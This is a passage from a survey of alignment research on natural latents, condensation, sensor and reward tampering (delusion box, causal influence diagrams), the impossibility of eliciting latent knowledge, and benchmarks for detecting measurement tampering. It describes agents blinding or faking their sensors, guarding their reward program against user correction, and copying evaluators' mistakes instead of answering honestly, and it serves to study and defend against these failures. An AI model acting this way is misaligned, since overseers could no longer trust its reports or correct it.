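I is again mutual information, measured in bits. The left side contains the two redundancy errors, which measure how much each view would add to our knowledge of the latent if we already had the other. Their sum equals the information in the latent beyond what the views share, plus any agreement between the views that the latent doesn't explain. Making a latent explain more therefore tends to make it harder to read from one view.

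If the two views are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, a latent that explains all their agreement has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits per view. This bound approaches half a bit as the views become identical, though the error drops to zero when they are exactly identical. Letting the latent leave some agreement unexplained gives a better compromise between the two errors, at about a fifth of a bit.

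Carol's coin shows the same trade-off. The bias explains all the agreement between her two batches, but a second batch adds about half a bit to her knowledge of the bias, however long the batches are, because doubling the data halves the variance of her estimate. The median is much easier to recover from either batch, but it explains less of the agreement.

An error of a fifth of a bit is minor when two views share dozens of bits, as two long videos of the same room do, but if the views have little in common, the error may be as large as all the information they share.

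### Is "diamond" a natural latent?

Whether a variable qualifies as a natural latent depends on which observables we choose. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are images from two cameras in the vault. A natural latent has to be readable from either image alone, so it can't distinguish a diamond from a replica that looks the same to both cameras. "A diamond-like object is present" might therefore qualify, but "a diamond is present" would qualify only if such replicas were so rare that the two variables hardly ever differed.

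But the observables can also be parts of the physical system instead of sensor readings, like the regions of gas in the gas example. If X₁ and X₂ are two halves of the stone, described atom by atom, either half is enough to determine whether the stone is carbon or glass, and most of what the halves have in common follows from that. "Diamond" then looks like a good natural latent, and a replica is no longer a problem.

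The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob already share variables for the two halves of the stone, and those variables are latent for anyone who sees only camera images. It can therefore extend an existing match between two models but can't establish the first match. This leaves a serious gap if the theorem is meant to solve the pointers problem, though the gap is less serious if the two models already match on many physical details.

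Dividing the world differently gives different natural latents, even when the physical details are the same. *The Concepts* describes two pistons that push against each other and contain different gases. Between the pistons, the natural latent is the pressure, which is the same in both. Between two regions inside one piston, the natural latent also includes the temperature and the density. For dogs, *The Concepts* uses two random groups of a thousand or more as the observables, since either group shows what dogs are generally like. Individual dogs can't be the observables because one might have three legs.

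A clustering algorithm can find the groups of animals and their typical features together, much as we can solve two equations for two unknowns. This addresses the apparent circularity of needing the features to choose the groups and the groups to find the features.

A commenter on *The Concepts* worried that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is one too, so a designer who searches a network for natural variables could find a mixture of the two. The commenter suspected that this problem would be easy to solve for "diamond" and much harder for "human values". The vault's two candidates are a milder version of the same problem, since both may be natural latents over different parts of the world.

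### Two agents who almost agree

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but a powerful AI would be useful largely because it predicted better than we do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that two models' natural latents can differ substantially even when their predictions differ only slightly, at least if we measure the difference in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as de Blanc did when he matched an old model to a new one.

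Suppose someone sends a million-bit message through a channel. Alice is almost certain the channel works, so the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain it is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions are then only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind.

For Alice, the natural latent between input and output is the whole message. For Bob it is empty, because he thinks the input and output are unconnected. The two latents differ by a million bits, even though each is an approximation with an error of only around a billionth of a bit.

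Some readers didn't see this as a flaw, because Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how a scientist divides up a subject. That seems fair, but the same problem could arise with the vault. Its camera is also a channel, and a planner that puts up a screen breaks it. The planner knows that the picture no longer depends on the stone, while the owner would need a lot of convincing. Their natural latents may therefore fail to match when the owner most needs a translation.

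One partial repair is to build the latents by redrawing each observable at random given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's latents still contain very different amounts of information, but each value of the latent implies nearly the same thing about the message for Alice as for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell extended this to a general bound, which they call mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

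*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution* (2024) covers an agent that averages over several hypotheses. If a latent stays natural however the agent reweights the hypotheses, it is natural under each one. This would help an owner who gave some weight to the planner's view of the world. In the channel example, any latent that keeps the whole message would fail this condition, because it stops being natural once the broken channel has substantial weight.

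### Soares's criticism and the missing examples

Nate Soares reviewed an earlier version of Wentworth's mathematics in March 2023 and shared the hope behind it. Anyone predicting the speed of one molecule in a gas after a long time has to use the energy of the gas, however intelligent they are, unless they can simulate every collision. If "tree" and "window" were even slightly like "energy" in this respect, we might be able to recognise those concepts in an alien mind.

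But the theorem Soares examined applied only to infinitely many variables, and he couldn't find a version that worked for finitely many. He objected to Wentworth that there are only finitely many windows. He also objected that another result assumed a small summary of the data existed, when the interesting question was why such summaries exist so often.

Later work has dealt with the first complaint. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) presents its handling of approximations as a major piece that had been missing, and the 2025 theorems need only two observables and state their errors explicitly. The second complaint still partly applies. The theorems describe what follows if a natural latent exists, and the information-theoretic results describe when one does, but neither shows that the things people care about are natural latents. Soares guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows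 would admit very many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind used would depend on its design, training and goals.

Worked examples could help to settle this, but there are few of them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, coins and trees, and rarely discuss anything like friendship or loyalty. It proposes a list of concepts to try:

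- balls, and one particular ball called Bluey
- oranges
- a container of gas
- dogs, and one particular dog called Fido
- monogamy
- consciousness

The list was only a plan, and its author had not yet constructed latents for these concepts. Readers soon suggested harder concepts. Chairs may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them, so an agent that never sits might have no use for the concept. Honesty may apply only between agents who communicate as rough equals. We don't usually think that someone who puts out an ant trap is lying to the ants, and a superintelligent AI might not think of deceiving us as lying either.

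Diamonds, like the gas and the oranges, are among the easier cases on the list, so success with them is not evidence about monogamy.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is motivated by a similar hope but allows many latents at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only goal is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

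Ordinary compression would put everything into one dense notebook, which the clerk would have to fetch for even the simplest question. Separate notebooks for each question would repeat a lot of material. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, the equations are better kept in their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. Keeping the amount the clerk must fetch small for every possible set of questions pushes the library towards something like a sensible set of concepts.

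In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables and the notebooks are latents. For a set of questions A, the score is

Σ H(Λₛ | latents above Λₛ) ≥ H(X_A).

The sum covers every latent that contributes to at least one answer in A, and the latents "above" Λₛ are those that contribute to all the same answers and at least one other. H(X_A) is the information in the answers, so the sum can't be smaller than H(X_A). A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions A.

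*A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives the example of 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does as well as possible on questions about every point. It does badly on questions about only the last few, because answering them requires retrieving all the earlier points. A model with latents for the clusters and the groups does well on nearly all sets of questions.

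Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the same answers perfectly, each latent in one system, together with the latents above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Approximate versions hold for imperfect condensations. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result, in which a single latent contributes to every answer.

Condensation allows many latents, so it better fits a realistic world model, which might have variables for the stone, its facets and its atoms. But it shares some of the older theory's weaknesses. In a perfect condensation, each answer a latent contributes to must be enough on its own to determine the latent, and sometimes no condensation comes close to meeting this requirement. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule about fetching every tagged notebook is artificial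 but important to the results.

In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) would like more natural examples than the current ones, which involve sums of dice rolls. Even a picture of a tree is difficult. One latent might give the tree's rough shape and others the details of its branches, but if the branches are nearly as large as the tree, there may be no clean way to separate the shape from the details. In such cases, Eisenstat hopes to show that each variable in one model corresponds to a few variables in the other, a weaker but still useful guarantee.

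Both people also have to start from the same list of questions. If every question on the owner's list has the same answer for a diamond and a good replica, a perfect condensation of those answers has no variable for the difference, because recording it would only make the notebooks longer.

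## Formal agent models of sensor tampering and the limits of feedback

The theorems on translation concern models that only predict. A planner also acts, and some of its actions, such as putting a screen in front of the vault's camera, change what its sensors show. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of such agents to work out when they benefit from tampering with their sensors.

### The delusion box

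In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an ideal agent much like AIXI a device they called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. At each step the world produces an observation *oᵉ*, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ),

where *d* is a program the agent chooses as part of its action. At first *d* passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, including one that shows it the same picture forever.

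Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in what they maximise. The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1. It can program the box to make every reward 1. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ if it does without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r̄), so the agent will use the box at the latest when

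P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. Exploring the world will eventually make it that confident.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is to receive certain observations and the box can supply them sooner than the world can. So does a prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly and therefore programs the box to output something easy to predict. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It learns nothing from watching the output of its own program, so it won't use the box consistently.

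Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", since they don't prove all of them rigorously. They also consider what happens if the world can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets full reward for as long as its code survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to survive. Similarly, a planner that had put up a screen might care about nothing in the vault except whether anyone is coming to switch it off.

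### Utility computed from the model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed avoiding sensor tampering by basing utility on the agent's model of the world. Hibbard gave the example of caring whether his dogs were happy while they were out of sight, probably in the kitchen. Watching a film on television would change what Hibbard saw and heard, but not his beliefs about the dogs.

Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first finds the program *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations, giving shorter programs more weight. Then it works out how likely each sequence *z* of the program's internal states is, and averages the utility over them:

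u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

The history has to include actions so that an agent that remembers turning on the delusion box can treat what the box shows as no evidence about the world. In the vault, if the planner had just put up the screen, a picture of a diamond would leave the probability of a diamond at 0.10.

In Hibbard's main example, the world has three hidden on-off variables. Two of them appear on the agent's two sensors, and the agent scores a point at each step if it correctly guesses the third. The variables usually run through a cycle of seven patterns, but each step has a 1% chance of a disruption. The agent can override its sensors. When it does so for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the override. Something behind the sensors must therefore have continued the cycle, which is how the agent discovers the third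 variable. It then has a good reason to leave the sensors alone, because if it can't see the disruptions, its guesses will gradually become no better than chance. In a second example, an agent that keeps watching scores 0.875 on average, compared with 0.5 for one that blinds itself.

Hibbard acknowledges that these are two examples and not a general proof. Hibbard also notes that in a world with no randomness, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for its sensors. It would then have no particular reason to avoid the box. The model also has to be accurate. The short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

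Hibbard's biggest assumption is that an algorithm can find the right variable in the agent's model. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard has the designer write a specification, which the algorithm later matches to something in the model. In the main example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. A more realistic goal might be that John Smith is healthy, with descriptions and recordings to help the agent recognise him. The specification might then fit nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard doesn't discuss how the matching algorithm would work.

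So Hibbard's proposal removes the reason to put up the screen, provided someone first solves the pointers problem. It helps less with the glass replica, because a specification made of pictures and descriptions of diamonds would probably fit a diamond-like object just as well.

### Rewards that leave no trace

Hibbard's third variable affects what the sensors show later, so the agent can learn about it. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks what an agent can learn if its reward depends on states it doesn't observe. Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa.

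Some of these problems can't be solved by learning. Suppose an agent has two buttons. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The two states look the same, so the agent can't find out which button is better, however many times it presses them.

We could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen, just as we could turn *u(z)* into a value for images and actions. This doesn't change the reward the agent expects from any policy, but it hides how badly the agent is doing. Both buttons now seem to give a reward of exactly one half, so the agent appears to be losing nothing, even though an agent that knew the right button would get twice as much. Kosoy therefore uses the hidden reward itself to measure regret, the gap between the agent's results and those of an agent that knew the true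 environment from the start.

Kosoy argues that the problem in this example is that rewards are attached to labels that make no observable difference, as if Alice cared about a being whose existence had no effect on anything. Kosoy instead gives rewards to "instrumental states", which are defined by the observations that would follow from each possible course of action. Two states that lead to the same observations under every course of action count as one state, so they get the same reward. The reward for a coin toss between two states must also be the average of their rewards.

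Kosoy proves that for any continuous reward of this kind, there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began. Running the experiment may reduce the reward. For example, suppose a paperclip maker works levers on the outside of a closed box. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but doing so sets off machinery inside that ruins the paperclips. It should check occasionally while it is learning, then keep the shutter closed and make paperclips it can't see.

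Kosoy also proves that an agent can learn to do well in some of these settings. In one example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs one. If such experiments take a limited time on average and no mistake is irreversible, there are policies whose regret shrinks towards zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study a related setting, in which an agent may have to ask a human or switch on a monitor to see its reward.

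With this approach, the designer can value diamond and glass in the vault differently even if nobody ever uses a heat probe to tell them apart. The probe would give different readings for the two, so they are different instrumental states. The reward depends only on actions and observations, so it still makes sense when the ontology changes. But someone has to define the reward over instrumental states, and Kosoy leaves open how to extend a reward defined in one ontology to all of them, which was more or less de Blanc's problem.

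A replica that passed every test available to the agent would count as a diamond. If the agent is destroyed, it observes nothing afterward, whether or not the diamond is safe, so the two outcomes are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. Kosoy points out that a bodyguard robot with such a reward would have no reason to block a bullet with its body.

### Causal influence diagrams

Hibbard and Kosoy each analyse a particular design. Causal influence diagrams make it easier to compare several. A causal influence diagram is a graph of cause and effect that also marks an agent's decisions and the quantities it is rewarded for. Decisions are squares, rewards are diamonds and everything else is a circle. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes it. A simple diagram of the vault would contain these two paths:

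action → stone → camera image → reward

action → screen → camera image → reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses two rules to read such diagrams. First, an agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Second, if every path from the thing to a reward goes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to get better information. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the effect along it could be zero.

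Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with its inputs. They illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on the grid will correct the program if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on two switches that change the program's rewards for rocks and for diamonds.

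| Design | What the agent maximises | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whatever the program pays at each moment | Makes the program pay for both, and collects both |
| Current reward, expecting changes | What today's program would pay, knowing that its later self will follow a later program | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | What today's program would pay, planning as if the program will stay the same | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds |
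| Direct learning | What the user really wants, inferred from the user's feedback | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | What the program would have paid if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The second agent doesn't want to change its reward program, but it wants to protect it, even from correction by the user. The third has neither incentive, as long as the program affects the world only through the agent's actions and bases reward only on the state of the world. These conditions can fail. For example, if other people can read the program, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

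A direct learner can't tamper with its goal, because nothing it does can affect what the user really wants. Its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative, but Everitt and colleagues warn that this might lead it to forcibly interrogate the user. The designer also has to tell the agent how feedback relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes what the user wants and so can't learn the relationship from data. A counterfactual agent avoids this difficulty by learning how the user changes the program, but it may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

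In Everitt and colleagues' example of input tampering, an agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The reward program counts the diamonds that appear to be in the goal area, so a standard agent covers its lens in pictures and goes there. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history and give it only if the agent has taken exactly the right steps, but a designer who knew those steps could program them directly.

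The other remedy, from Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs. If the agent also plans as though its predictor will never change, it has no reason to tamper with the predictor. Everitt and colleagues say this solves the problem only if the reward program can read the beliefs correctly. For instance, one predictor might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one might store it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward program would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing outside the machine had changed.

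The beliefs also have to be about the diamonds. Tracking the real diamonds in this grid helps a predictor predict later observations because the agent can clear its lens and see them again, but it would not help if the diamonds could never affect another observation.

The diagrams also show a drawback of giving the overseers their own camera. If the agent and the reward program share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the view to plan. With separate cameras, the agent can block the overseers' view without losing its own, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

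The pointers problem arises when the designer draws the diagram and decides which features of the world matter to the task. A camera with a picture in front of it still works correctly, because it shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because the picture changes how the image relates to the "task-relevant features" of the world. If the designer writes "diamond-like object" in the diagram instead of "diamond", a planner that replaces the diamond with a glass replica has completed its task.

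### The impossibility theorem

Christiano and colleagues argued informally that feedback might produce a human simulator instead of an honest reporter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to turn this argument into a theorem.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same report and reward answers they judge correct. They can easily check an answer about the temperature, but they would also like to ask whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't reward an answer for matching something they haven't observed.

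The theorem depends on three definitions:

- A variable is *latent* for someone making a decision if they don't observe it directly. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. The variables that matter here are those latent for the developers, whether or not the AI observes them.
- An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model, given what the AI has observed. It is truthful if it is correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally be honest and wrong.
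- An agent is *robustly capable* if it gets the highest expected reward possible, not just in one environment but after any change to it. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads zero. If the reward depends on the real wind, a robustly capable agent that knows about the fault will stop trusting the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle a question, its best guess will always be correct, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty. But the reward comes from an evaluator, which can only compare the agent's answer with the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would give is an "evaluation simulator". The human simulator is the case in which the evaluator is a person.

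If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward. This makes Yudkowsky's strawberry argument more precise by limiting it to predictable mistakes. If the agent couldn't predict that the human would slip on the banana peel, its best guess about the button is still its best guess about the strawberry.

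The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make one in at least one situation outside training. If, for all the developers know, the training method could produce any of the agents that do equally well in training, then it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two objectives:

U = 1 if the answer is the most probable truth, and 0 otherwise

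Ũ = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's, and 0 otherwise.

The evaluator is always right in training, so the two objectives reward exactly the same answers there. An agent that maximises Ũ in every situation therefore also gets the highest possible score on U throughout training, and an indifferent method may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer, even though its own model contains the right one.

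For example, suppose the developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny, which was true of every day in training. Then wildfire smoke blocks the sun on a warm, dry day. If an honest agent and an evaluation simulator both know about the smoke, the honest agent says the sun wasn't shining, while the simulator says it was.

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption of indifference. Christiano and colleagues had already described the tie between the two kinds of reporter. The theorem adds a clear statement of what one has to assume for the tie to be a problem, which makes it easier to see how the problem could be avoided.

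The theorem shows that training *may* go wrong, but it gives no probability. A method that produced honest agents 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour. Two agents that give the same answers can differ internally, so it doesn't rule out methods that read a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. It also doesn't cover a method that developers know to favour honest agents for some other reason, such as speed. ARC's penalties on the reporter were attempts to find such a method.

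In other respects, the theorem makes the problem easier than it is. It assumes that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, that the developers and the AI use the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. Perfect feedback therefore can't guarantee an honest answer even when it is clear what the question refers to.

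Economists have ways to make people reveal what they privately think. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner actually receives the object, whereas developers want an AI to answer honestly after training, when its answer doesn't affect what it gains or loses.

### Learning from mistaken judgements

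If the problem is that evaluators make mistakes, knowing what they believed might help. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the robot learned to put it there. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the approval was still good evidence of what these people wanted, because they believed the hand had grasped the ball and liked that. The mistake was to treat it as approval of what the robot had actually done.

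Lang and Forré assume that people judge events by their features, such as whether the ball is in the hand, and that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. If *rₖ* is how much the evaluator values feature *k*, then

true value of an outcome = Σ λₖ · rₖ

evaluator's rating = Σ εₖ · rₖ.

Here *λₖ* is how much of feature *k* is really present, and *εₖ* is how much the evaluator believes is present. The evaluator's ontology is the rule that assigns the true features to each course of events. The features, the ontology and the beliefs make up a "human belief model". If we know this model, we can infer the values *rₖ* from the ratings, then apply them to what really happened.

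Suppose the vault's owner rates three videos (the numbers are invented), and cares only about the diamond and damage to the building.

| Video | What the owner believes | Rating | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Diamond safe, no damage | 10 | The same |
| A thief breaks the door and takes the diamond | Diamond gone, damage | −2 | The same |
| A perfect screen hides an empty vault | Diamond safe, no damage | 10 | Diamond gone, no damage |

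The first two ratings show that the diamond is worth 10 and damage is worth −2. The outcome in the third video is therefore worth 0, although the owner rated it 10.

This doesn't always work. Suppose we add "a diamond-like object is present" to the list of features. In all three videos the owner believes either that both a diamond and a diamond-like object are present or that neither is. From the ratings, we can then infer only that the two are worth 10 together. The diamond could be worth 10 and the diamond-like object nothing, or the other way round, in which case a glass replica would be as good as a diamond.

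Lang and Forré prove exactly what remains uncertain. The ratings stay the same if we add to the true values any set of values that would give a rating of zero to everything the evaluator was shown. If no such addition changes the value of an outcome that could really happen, the ratings determine how good every possible outcome is, and Lang and Forré call the belief model complete.

One more video of the vault could remove the ambiguity. If a jeweller exposes a replica on camera and the owner gives that video 0, we learn that a diamond-like object is worth nothing by itself, even if every other replica still fools the owner. Lang and Forré have a similar example in which an evaluator rates computer code. If the evaluator never notices a security flaw in any of the code, the ratings are consistent with liking security flaws. Adding one program with a flaw that the evaluator notices removes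 the ambiguity. Prior knowledge can also remove it, for instance if we already know that two of the values are always opposite.

This result is more hopeful than the impossibility theorem, and the two are compatible because Lang and Forré assume much more. They assume that we know what the evaluator believed about each video, and that we know the ontology, so that we can say whether any real course of events includes a diamond. A planner could use the recovered values only if someone had connected "diamond" to the right variable in its world model, which is the pointers problem. Lang and Forré give an extreme case in which the only feature is "goodness", so knowing the belief model would mean already knowing the values it was supposed to reveal.

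Nobody can write down a person's exact belief model, but Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace it if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building the richer model from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, hoping that human concepts are simple combinations of the network's internal features. They haven't tested this. A richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so removing that ambiguity may take more ratings, including some from people who can tell that they are looking at a fake.

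## Experiments on telling real outcomes from tampered measurements

The impossibility theorem does not rule out methods that read a model's internal states. Researchers can test these methods by building cases of tampering where they know the real outcome. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, ran the first large test of this kind. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets in which all the measurements can look good even when the outcome is bad.

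In each dataset, a language model reads about some events and learns to predict several yes-or-no measurements of a single outcome. Some examples are "trusted", meaning they are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements match the outcome. The rest are "untrusted", and their measurements may be wrong. An example whose measurements are all good is a real positive if the outcome is also good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. The task is to turn the model into a detector that separates real from fake positives, without training it on the true outcomes of untrusted examples.

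A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. (Statisticians call this the AUROC.)

### A vault written in Python

One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a "Diamond" object. A protector takes one to four actions, and a robber takes three to five. The program then prints the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents, which should include the word "Diamond". The diamond is safe if a Diamond object is still in the list after both have acted.

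In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, fixes the shine reading at the diamond's value, and rewrites the vault's description of itself. The robber takes the diamond, and all three measurements still look good.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for actions. The easy ones never produce good measurements without a diamond. The training set has 5,000 trusted examples, half of them with a safe diamond, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only bad measurements, and 15% have measurements that disagree.

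The other datasets have the same structure but less tidy material. For one of them, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. The "true" outcome is also GPT-4's judgement of whether the money is really in the account.

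In another dataset, the question is whether a computer program is correct, and the measurements are its test results. Suppose the program should add two numbers, and the tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. A program that doubles the first number passes both tests, so it is a fake positive.

The last dataset is very artificial, as Roger and colleagues admit. A model rewrites a text to include joy, predictions and a film reference if the text meets a certain condition. Other instructions can add similar elements, and the detector has to classify whether the text met the condition.

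### Finding the fakes

As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of them:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

Training the probe adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* but leaves the network unchanged. If the network has to track the diamond to predict the measurements, some weighted sum of its activations may show whether the diamond is there. A probe that found this sum would be a simple kind of direct translator. But because the network has learned to predict the measurements, another weighted sum shows whether they will all look good. The two sums give the same answers on trusted examples.

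Roger and colleagues tried four main ways of getting a detector to generalise correctly:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree. If the shine is right and the hardness is wrong, something has probably interfered. The probe learns to separate these examples from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that fooled every measurement.
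- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, real and fake together. The hope is that the fakes look stranger to the probe than the real ones.
- *Concept erasure* removes from the activations the direction that shows whether all the measurements are good, then trains a probe on the trusted examples using what is left.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the whole model on the individual measurements, but trains its overall verdict only on examples that can't be fake positives.

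They compared these methods with two simple baselines. One trained the model on the trusted examples, and the other trained it on the measurements from all the examples. To set a ceiling on performance, they trained a probe on the true outcomes.

| Method | Vault | Stories | Text conditions | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | 0.93 | Best method, at 0.86 | Best method | Worse than the baselines |
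| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 | Beat the baselines | Beat the baselines | Worse than the baselines |
| Concept erasure | Beat the baselines | Beat the baselines | No reported gain | Worse than the baselines |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | Failed | Failed | Worse than the baselines |
| Ceiling | Above every method | Nearly perfect | Well above every method | Low, but well above every method |

Roger and colleagues describe the vault results inconsistently. In one place they say none of the four methods comes close to the ceiling, and in another they say all four do. A score of 0.93 means the detector ranks the fake above the real positive in about 7 pairs out of 100. To use the detector, people would also have to choose a cut-off without knowing the true outcomes. Roger and colleagues tried to set one that would let through 5% of the fakes by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores.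 The best two methods then let through 3.8% and 3.5%, which is encouragingly close.

A probe trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5 on the stories, so it usually ranked the fakes above the real positives. Roger and colleagues deliberately made this dataset difficult. In many of the untrusted stories, the AI really does make the money, but by hacking or forgery, which resembles tampering with the audit.

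No method beat the baselines on the programs. The model was poor at predicting the test results, so it may not have worked out whether a program was correct. The datasets of programs and text conditions also lack cases where a failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence. The same team's post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that such evidence is a main reason to expect tampering to be easier to detect than other things a model knows. ARC similarly hoped that half-finished tampering would make the camera recordings inconsistent, but both ideas have trouble with plans that protect the cameras from a thief.

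### Diamond detectors and tampering detectors

The vault scores are weak evidence that the best probes found the model's "diamond" variable, because the probes may have detected tampering instead. Cases in which the diamond is safe but somebody has also rigged a sensor would help distinguish the two, since a diamond detector would give them a high score and a tampering detector would give them a low one. Roger and colleagues left these cases out of the test set, although they make up half of the data their program generated, because either kind of detector could be used to stop rewarding tampering. However, if a planner's goal was the absence of tampering, an empty vault with untampered sensors would meet it.

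Two further checks suggest that the methods work partly for unintended reasons. Replacing Python's keywords and symbols with random letters hardly changed the scores, so the detectors seem to rely mostly on patterns in the data and very little on what the model had already learned about Python. Half of the exclusion fine-tuning procedure, used alone, scored 0.90, about the same as the whole procedure, so the explanation that inspired the method is probably not why it works.

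The detectors did about as well on kinds of tampering that were left out of training. Roger and colleagues made eight versions of the dataset, each without a random quarter of the hard actions, and tested the detectors on the missing ones.

### Two classifiers that disagree

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues repeated the search for evidence of tampering and scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they give as the original results. They suspect the improvement comes from small differences in how the predictor was trained, and warn against comparing the figures directly.

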